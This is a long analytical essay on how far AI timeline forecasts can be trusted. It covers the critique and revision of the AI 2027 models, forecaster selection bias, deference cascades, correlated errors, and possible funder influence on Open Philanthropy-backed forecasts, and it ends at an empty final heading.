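A computational physicist who writes as titotal read the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. Titotal's main complaint is that the authors had little evidence for the superexponential curve, even though it largely determines the result. The original simulations varied many inputs but fixed the shrinkage of the doubling time, one of the most influential numbers in the model, at 10%. They also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes. The simulations therefore couldn't show how much the result depends on either number.

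A Reddit user tested the starting horizon by reducing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still around the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 2026 date looked absurd because an AI that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work is useless.

titotal also compared two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. A larger set of six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, gave dates for a superhuman coder from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. titotal didn't endorse any of them. The point was that the data couldn't choose between them, so the forecast depended on the authors' choice.

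The authors preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds time for the remaining differences between doing well on such tasks and doing real work at an AI company. They had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation instead used a date each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates, though Jurkovic's most common date fell well outside the curve's range.

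The model also failed a test against the past. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI research about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3% to 30%. Such a test can expose a bad model structure without anyone choosing new input ranges.

Adjustable code hadn't been enough to expose these problems. *The practical value of flawed models* says its author had already tried the simulation and turned off the superexponential curve because it looked suspicious, but had missed how strange the curve was and many of the other flaws. Changing an option takes a minute, but to find these flaws titotal had to derive the equations from the code.

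### The reply and the revised model

The *AI 2027* authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The model fit the past poorly largely because of a bug in how it increased AI's contribution to research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it made research 3.06 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections together, including those prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

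They defended the superexponential curve and thought they should have given it more weight. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would beat humans at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one long task should carry over to others.

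The first argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. The horizon could double at a steady rate until shortly before AI overtakes people at everything. Lifland tried to check the curve's shape by estimating how hard each doubling would be, without looking at what his estimates implied. The estimates suggested that the model's curve accelerated too early, but he kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

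The authors had a good answer to the 15-nanosecond test. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. The Reddit user made the AI much weaker but didn't lengthen the doubling time. Testing one input at a time can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as hide the joint effect of several inputs.

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two using Lifland's median inputs. The old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the superexponential curve and in September 2028 with a constant doubling time. The new model gave December 2031. The authors break down the five-year difference from the first of those dates as follows:

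| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI's help with research, partly because new ideas get harder to find | About 2 years |
| Including the computers needed for experiments | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | About 1 year |
| Other updated inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changing how the model worked, and only about seven months came from slower-than-expected growth in AI's measured 80% time horizon. Readers could not have found the other flaws by varying the old model's listed inputs within their published ranges. Lifland had partly allowed for such flaws, since his own median was later than his model's.

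The choice of curve still mattered in the new model. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought the prediction forward to 2030. The authors published these results and let readers choose the curve, which answered part of titotal's complaint.

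By August 2026, Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, to November 2027, and in November the AI Futures Project announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". The original model gave a similar date for a superhuman coder, but only because of mistakes that its authors have since corrected, so the newer forecasts don't vindicate it.

### Who chooses the ranges and the structure

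The August 2026 update included a more ambitious structural test. It estimated the date of the Automated Coder by separately extrapolating time horizons, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident.

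If the time-horizon curve alone had produced the early date, the other two methods should have given later ones. The agreement is therefore some evidence against titotal's main worry, at least for the newer model. But the three methods only set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the model was the same, and the same three people chose the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen results from a simplified version before setting his inputs for the programmer speed-up.

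Publishing a sensitivity analysis makes it hard for an author to hide how much a date depends on a listed input, because anyone who doubts the input can change it and see how the date changes. But an author can still, through bias or by accident, choose a range that leaves out the values a sceptic would consider, or equations that can't produce a late date.

Experiments in other fields show how much analysts' choices can affect results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a similar experiment, in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their results ranged from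 clearly negative to clearly positive. A single team's own sensitivity tests would probably have shown much less uncertainty.

In Breznau's experiment, the researchers' prior beliefs explained very little of the variation in results. Different defensible choices can evidently produce very different results without anyone favouring a conclusion. An unusual forecast date therefore isn't good evidence of bias, even when it depends heavily on the modeller's choices. Timeline forecasters may be more exposed to bias than Breznau's teams, though, because they have less data and many have built careers on the subject.

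The *AI 2027* forecast included a small comparison of different forecasters' predictions, in which FutureSearch expected superhuman coders to arrive much later than its co-authors did. A stronger test would give METR's data to several teams with no stake in the answer and have each build its own model before seeing anyone else's predicted date.

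## How many independent opinions there are

Readers who can't test a forecast directly usually check whether other forecasters agree with it. Agreement among a dozen forecasters may be weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expected AI to arrive late may never have become forecasters, and most of the dozen may have taken their dates from one or two of the others.

### Who becomes a forecaster

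Imagine 100 students who all know the same amount about AI. Their honest guesses about when human-level AI will arrive are spread evenly from 10 to 90 years from now, so the median is 50. If only the 25 who expect it soonest go into the field, the field's median will be 20 years and everyone else's will be 60. The field's median will then be 30 years earlier than the whole group's, even though nobody has changed their mind.

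AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, looked for this effect in a MIRI dataset of public predictions. AI Impacts (2015) sorted the people who made them into four groups. For each prediction, it worked out roughly the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for predictions since 2000:

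| Group | Number of predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Researchers working on general AI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, and that those who think general AI is close are more likely to specialise in it. Since most published predictions come from these two groups, it concludes that the predictions are probably decades too early.

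Expertise could also explain the gap. People who work on general AI may know about progress that other researchers have missed, which would make their earlier dates more accurate. AI Impacts admits that this is hard to rule out, and treats the size of the gap as a probable upper limit on the bias. The futurists expected AI as early as the specialists did, presumably without the same technical knowledge, which suggests selection, but there were only six of them. A separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

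The predictions are also older than the models in dispute, so they are evidence that this bias can occur in the field, but not that it occurred at Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts expects the bias only to the extent that a prediction depends on personal judgement, which in a timeline model means the authors' choice of inputs and structure.

Surveys of AI safety leaders have a more obvious selection problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. On one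 reading of its graph, the middle half of the answers about full automation runs from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Selection probably explains much of the difference, but full automation is also a harder milestone, and AI advanced quickly in the two years between the surveys.

People who think AGI is a century away, or who worry mainly about the harm AI does now, are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, told them to read memos by leading holders of those views, and then presented a poll of them as what leaders in the field think. An organiser agreed that the group was selective, but said that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos got attention, and that many had probably answered the poll before reading any.

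### How a cascade forms

Forecasters who start with different expectations can still end up repeating one another. Two economics papers showed in 1992 that this can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defined an informational cascade as a situation in which people do best to copy those before them, whatever their own information suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version.

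Suppose people take turns predicting whether AI will arrive by 2040. At the outset, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

1. The first person has only their own evidence, and follows it.
2. The second person can work out the first person's evidence from the answer. If their own evidence agrees, they give the same answer. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and the model assumes that they follow their own.
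3. If the first two agreed, the third person knows of two pieces of evidence on one side and has at most one on the other. They do best to agree too, even if their own evidence disagrees.
4. The third answer therefore tells the fourth person nothing new. The fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

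The first two people are both right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. Disagreement only restarts the process, so the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16

The chance that the group is wrong stays at 16% however large the group is, because answers given after a cascade starts add no evidence. If 101 people with equally good evidence voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. The 16% figure depends on what people do when the evidence cancels out. In the original 1992 model, they toss a coin, and the group is wrong about 25% of the time.

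*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people are choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Before anyone gets a private tip, A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them then get tips that B is better, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so the second falls back on the 51% and also chooses A. Everyone else does the same, although together they have overwhelming evidence for B. If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

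A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse it. A sudden change of opinion in a community therefore doesn't show that the new evidence was strong.

Forecasters are less prone to this kind of cascade than diners, because they can answer with a year or a probability. Someone whose evidence points to later AI can say 2045 instead of 2040, and others can learn from the difference. Cascades can disappear when people can adjust their answers finely enough, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) argues that cascades can still occur even then, if people can choose when to act. Forecasters also lose much of the detail when they sort themselves into "short" and "long" timelines, or when they adopt somebody's published median unchanged.

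Double-counting is probably the bigger problem. Suppose Cotra's opinion should triple a reader's odds on AI by 2040. A reader who hears it from five friends, and doesn't realise that they all got it from her, will multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243.

A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. Almost none could explain why, except that smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people had added little or nothing to his opinion.

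### Whom people defer to

*Deference on AI timelines* surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong in October 2022 to test its author's suspicion that everything the community knew about timelines might come from about ten people. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own view each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving first choices more points than third choices made little difference to the results.

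The survey also groups people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. It puts Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an "Open Philanthropy cluster", so even this short list contains fewer independent opinions than people.

Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents probably didn't represent the forums' users, let alone the people who build timeline models. The rankings don't show how much weight people gave to each name. The answer "my own view" is especially hard to interpret, because respondents had to decide for themselves how much checking makes a view their own, and having an independent view sounds impressive. One respondent later suspected that they had claimed an independent view when they mostly had confusion, doubts about other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. This respondent could still feel the influence of Cotra's forecast of 2040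 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years. The survey may therefore understate how much people deferred to others.

Deference may have made some of their dates later rather than earlier. In 2022, Cotra's median was 2040, so people who would otherwise have agreed with Kokotajlo moved to later dates if they deferred to her.

*AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky's summary of the evidence, lists nine in-depth pieces, six of which are Open Philanthropy reports. These include biological anchors, Carlsmith's brain report and Davidson's study of other technologies' track records. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-CEO, disclosed the connection and noted that outside experts had reviewed four of the six. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but thought that waiting for a mature field of experts could take too long. He recalled that before commissioning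 the reports, he and his colleagues had only vague versions of the arguments, mostly or entirely picked up from other people.

Only three of the nine pieces give probabilities of advanced AI by particular years. In Karnofsky's reading, a survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance by about 2060, biological anchors gave a 50% chance by about 2055, and Davidson's study gave a 20% chance by 2100. The agreement between the first two is more informative than another in-house report would have been, because most of the surveyed researchers had no connection to Open Philanthropy. However, their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

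### What twenty forecasts are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of related sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, r. This is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The average of n independent forecasts has 1/n of the variance of a single forecast. With correlated errors, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so the forecasts are worth this many independent ones:

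effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones, and eighty more would add almost nothing. If the correlation is r, no number of forecasts can be worth more than 1/r independent ones, so one forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than dozens who think alike.

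The value of r is hard to estimate for AI timelines. Researchers who study expert judgement can estimate it by asking experts many questions with known answers and checking whether the experts tend to be too high or too low on the same ones. They can't do this for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which will happen only once. Researchers could instead use forecasters' short-range predictions about benchmarks or spending, but forecasters who make the same mistakes about next year's benchmarks might make different ones about TAI.

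Errors can also be correlated without any deference. Two strangers who extrapolate METR's time horizons will both be wrong if the trend is misleading. But people who share a method can still disagree. In a 2023 dialogue, also called *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Kokotajlo both used compute-centric models but had very different medians.

The formula describes only errors that averaging can reduce, and averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. In the example of the 100 students, the average guess of the 25 who joined the field is still 30 years earlier than the whole group's.

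### Keeping opinions separate

The simplest remedy is for people to say whose opinion they are repeating. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that someone who just follows Cotra should mention that instead of saying "median 2040". Listeners could then count Cotra's opinion only once.

People who have thought about the question themselves can give two answers, one before deferring to anyone and one after. Banerjee offers some theoretical support for sharing the first, since in his model a group can do better if its first few members choose without seeing the others' choices. One forecaster explained in 2026 that they usually state probabilities closer to their view before deferring, to avoid deference cascades. Deferring to others would widen their range of dates and make their median later, so readers who want that person's best estimate need the second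 answer too.

It can be hard to tell the two answers apart. Another commenter on the 2022 post noted that someone who hears technical reasons for expecting AI soon may think they are judging the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Publishing the evidence helps because others can then check it. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a group that can see everyone's evidence, not just their choices, eventually corrects its mistakes. Cotra's adjustable spreadsheet gave readers some of her evidence, but not the evidence behind her guesses.

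A community can also go wrong by reacting against people it distrusts. If Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't produce AGI, for example, people who dismiss him may become more confident that it can. The commenter who raised this problem called it "anti-deference" and thought the community might be ignoring whole fields relevant to timelines, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

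Toby Ord recommended in 2026 that people respond to lasting disagreement among experts by keeping a broad range of dates instead of choosing a side. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord also thought it was reasonable to average the 2023 forecasts of Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. But an equal average would give two-thirds of the weight to two people who used the same kind of model. Correlated errors also bring forecasters' dates closer together than their uncertainty justifies. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance among the dates would be, on average, half the variance of the errors, so a reader who uses the spread of expert opinion as a guide would need a range wider than that spread.

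## Whether the main funder's money moved the forecasts

Since 2020 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded many of the best-known timeline models, either by employing their authors or by giving grants to the authors' organisations. If it favoured a particular answer, many of these forecasts could have shifted towards that answer and shared any mistake in it.

### What Coefficient Giving paid

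Epoch AI names everyone who has given it $70,000 or more, and lists these grants from Coefficient Giving:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" about AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to a mathematics benchmark |
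| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The grants total $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed donations with a dollar figure. The list leaves out small gifts and payments from clients. But Epoch had received only $2.1 million by March 2023. It released the Direct Approach that year and GATE in 2025, after the total had reached $13.2 million. The largest grant came too late to influence either model, unless the staff were already hoping for it.

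The first grant was explicitly connected to timelines. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as an organisation that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, has received about $17.8 million. Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million in December 2022, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records another $10.1 million in February 2025. The rest is $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy for an expert panel to forecast AI's progress and effects, and four smaller awards.

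### What a measured funding effect looks like

Medical researchers have measured how results differ when a company pays for a study. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report results that favoured the product, and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. They did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, so looking only for sloppy methods would not have revealed the difference.

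In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues found a more extreme pattern in trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company, the overall result favoured the company's own drug. Studies of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on who had paid for them. A company can get such a result without faking data, for example by comparing its drug with a poorly chosen dose of the rival.

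Sponsors can also decide what to publish. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive.

These researchers could compare many trials of similar products, and they knew which result each sponsor wanted. Nobody studying timelines has either advantage. Coefficient Giving's preferred date is much harder to identify, because an early date makes its spending on AI risk look urgent, while a late one gives that spending more time to work and, before ChatGPT, sounded more respectable.

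### How money could shape a timeline

Managers at Open Philanthropy chose some of the questions its researchers studied. Nick Beckstead prompted Davidson's 2021 report on the track record of other technologies, and Karnofsky prompted Davidson's report on economic growth. Davidson focused on the chance of AGI by 2036 partly so that readers could compare his estimate with the one Karnofsky had published in 2016. Choosing a question doesn't determine the answer, but researchers whose managers keep asking when AI will transform the world may spend less time on other questions about AI.

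A funder can also shift a field's average forecast by supporting the people it finds most convincing. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of TAI by 2070 below 4%, and the institute received its largest grant well after it had published that result. This is evidence against a crude version of the claim, in which the funder supports only groups whose results match its views. In February 2026, the funder, Coefficient Giving, warned applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than planned. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, which might be less welcoming to forecasters who doubt that AI will be transformative.

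Self-censorship would be harder to detect. An organisation that gets nearly all its donations from one donor has an obvious reason not to annoy that donor. Before Epoch takes on a partner, it considers whether it will have "full editorial independence". This protects it from a client or funder who demands changes, but it can't stop an employee from quietly dropping a project that the funder might dislike.

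Selective publication would also be hard to detect. Turner's team could count the unpublished trials because the companies had to report them to the regulator, but nobody keeps a register of timeline models. If Open Philanthropy had commissioned a forecast and then not published it, outsiders would probably never have found out. They can only examine what it did publish, some of which challenged the expectation that AI would arrive soon.

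### Davidson's forecast from past failures

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) asks what someone should believe if they know only how much effort has gone into AI since 1956 and that it hasn't yet produced AGI. As Epoch AI explains, this approach is very different from Cotra's because it doesn't depend on any view of how AI works.

Davidson treated each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded. The usual starting point for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every possible success rate is equally likely. For AGI, this implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their very first year. Davidson thought that was absurdly high and replaced it with a smaller chance, 1/X. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the calculation reduces to:

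chance of AGI in the next m years = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Here n is the number of years that have ended in failure. There were 64 of them by the end of 2020, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule sets X to 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's central value for X was 300, which gives 16/379, or 4%.

To choose X, he considered how often people had succeeded at comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies pursued by a serious scientific field. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000, for which the formula gives a 9% and 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036. The years of failure since 1956 lower the estimate less than one might expect. On this approach, someone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought in 1956 that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

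The chance rises if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in research effort instead of a calendar year, because AI research has been growing quickly and many such trials will fit into a short period. Counting researchers' time gave 8% by 2036, and counting the computation used in the largest AI systems gave 15%. Davidson gave each of the three methods an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. His overall estimates were:

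| Date | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Cotra's model gave a 78% chance of TAI by 2100. A few months later, her employer published an estimate about a quarter as high, which it would be unlikely to have done if it insisted on early dates.

Several facts limit how much this shows. Davidson offered the numbers as a starting point for people to adjust in light of other evidence, so 20% was not necessarily his own view. He also admitted that he sometimes chose inputs partly by whether the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable. An earlier belief could enter a model that way, although his result was slightly lower than Karnofsky's minimum. One academic who reviewed the report would not have bet money on its conclusions, objecting that a single probability hides how little anyone knows.

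### Roodman's curve and Davidson's doubts about it

Another Open Philanthropy report did point to a dramatic date. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied the size of the world economy from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period the economy usually grew faster as it got bigger. Without its random element and a small correction, Roodman's model is:

growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B

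If B were zero, the economy would grow at a constant rate. Roodman's estimate was about 0.55, so each doubling in the economy's size raises the growth rate by nearly half. Growth then accelerates until the economy becomes infinitely large on a date that Roodman put at 2047 (his median), give or take 16 years.

He did not believe that this would literally happen. He took it as a sign that the economy is unstable and might soar or collapse, and he thought AI was the most likely cause of another explosion in growth. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. He also noted that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

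The model also fits recent history badly. On this kind of curve, the annual growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before output becomes infinite. An economy 28 years from that point should therefore be growing by more than 6% a year, but actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was under 4% a year.

Davidson tested how much the forecast depended on ancient data, which are mostly guesswork. He also built an alternative that draws future changes in the growth rate at random from past ones and pays more attention to recent history. The table shows the median year in which each model expects annual growth to reach 30%:

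| Earliest data used | Roodman's model | Davidson's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Roodman's model fits the data poorly when the data start in 1300 or later, so the dates in the last three rows could easily be off by decades. Even so, leaving out the data from before the year 1000 delays his result by nearly half a century. Open Philanthropy paid for both the eye-catching forecast and the later analysis that showed how sensitive it was to the choice of data.

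These tests come from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which asked whether growth of more than 30% a year was plausible this century. For most of history, he argued, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback ended in about 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. AI that could replace human workers might restart it, because a growing economy could build more AI.

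In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) put the chance of sufficiently capable AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth would then follow at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives his overall estimate of a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He also gave at least a 25% chance to growth much slower than today's. Cotra's model had put the chance of TAI, which she defined by growth of 20% to 30% a year, far above 10%. Davidson's 10% is only a minimum, and his growth threshold is slightly higher than hers, but he was clearly less confident than she was.

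Economists from outside Open Philanthropy reviewed the report, and Open Philanthropy points readers to the reviews, including Davidson's exchanges with sceptical reviewers. Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, called it "thought-provoking" and praised its balance. Another reviewer accepted that AI might cause explosive growth but questioned how long it could last. Anton Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AIs might grow by 30% a year while the human economy did not, and Philip Trammell found a mistake in one of the proofs. In the most recent and comprehensive expert survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year until 2100. Davidson objected that the survey hadn't shown the experts the long-run data or asked them about explosive growth.

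The three reports weren't independent of Cotra's. She gave Davidson extensive guidance on the growth report, and he cited her forecast as one reason to think that advanced AI could arrive in time. He also moved away from his low figures, and two years later his takeoff model gave a median of 2043. He had switched to a method that uses much more information about AI, which is a good reason for a different answer. But the published reports alone can't rule out that colleagues pulled him towards their view.

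### Long timelines at Epoch

Some of the clearest dissent came from Epoch, after it had begun to depend on Open Philanthropy. The funder had given Epoch about $9 million by the time Epoch's Ege Erdil took part in the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo. Erdil's median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was about 40 years away, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo.

In April 2025 Epoch's newsletter published Erdil's essay *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines*, which argued that full automation of remote work was probably about two decades away. One of his reasons was that AI couldn't speed up its own development much without far more computing power. Epoch received $8.5 million that month and $22.7 million the following year.

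So Epoch evidently didn't lose its funding for publishing late dates. This doesn't show that late dates helped, because the funder may have valued Epoch's data on chips and spending, which are useful whatever date one believes. Erdil also left to start a company that spring, so the later grants weren't a reward for keeping him. A researcher as confident and well known as Erdil may also have been willing to say things that a junior colleague would not.

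### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that could change its mind. According to the contest announcement, entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. A panel of employees would judge the entries, basing two-thirds of the score on whether an essay raised points that changed a judge's beliefs and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

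David Thorstad asked for outside judges because a group that shares unusual views may not recognise a good objection to them. An organiser also worried about groupthink, but replied that outsiders couldn't say what would change Open Philanthropy's mind.

There were 135 entries, and Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners:

| Prize | Essay | Author | Question |
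|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH* | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Date |
| $50,000 | *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* | Quintin Pope | Risk |
| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment Is <1% Likely by Default* | David Wheaton | Risk |
| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Zach Freitas-Groff | Risk |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* | Michael Cohen | Risk |
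| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Alex Bates | Risk |

In their essay, Halperin and colleagues used interest rates to infer what investors expected. If people thought AI would soon make them rich, or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. They found no sign of such a rise, so either investors were wrong or transformative AI was probably not close.

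Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the XPT. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, and noted that it hadn't funded the tournament specifically.

Yudkowsky reads the contest as proof that Open Philanthropy was biased towards late dates. He is right that the prizes went to people who were less alarmed than the judges, as one of the organisers acknowledged. But only one of the six winning essays was about dates. The other five were about danger, and someone could agree with all of them and still expect AGI in 2028. *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, an essay listed on the page *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, argued for late dates more forcefully than any of the winners but did not receive a prize.

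The judges' forecasts give Yudkowsky better support. They put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, so every judge had a median later than 2043, while Cotra's published median for TAI was already 2040. No essay arguing for earlier dates won, even though the judges had more room to move in that direction. An essay that convinced them AGI by 2043 was 90% likely would have raised each judge's forecast by at least 45 percentage points, while one that convinced them it was 1% likely would have lowered each forecast by at most 44.

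Perhaps nobody submitted a good one. To find out, someone would have to sort all 135 entries by the direction they argued and ask readers with different views to grade them without knowing who had won. Schukraft conceded that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners, and said the judges didn't endorse everything in the essays they chose.

The contest is stronger evidence against the opposite charge, that the funder wanted everyone to expect AI soon, because such a funder had no need to pay people to argue otherwise. But the seven prizes totalled only $300,000, little more than 1% of Epoch's October 2026 grant, and an organiser told readers that the essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much.

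### What a fair comparison would need

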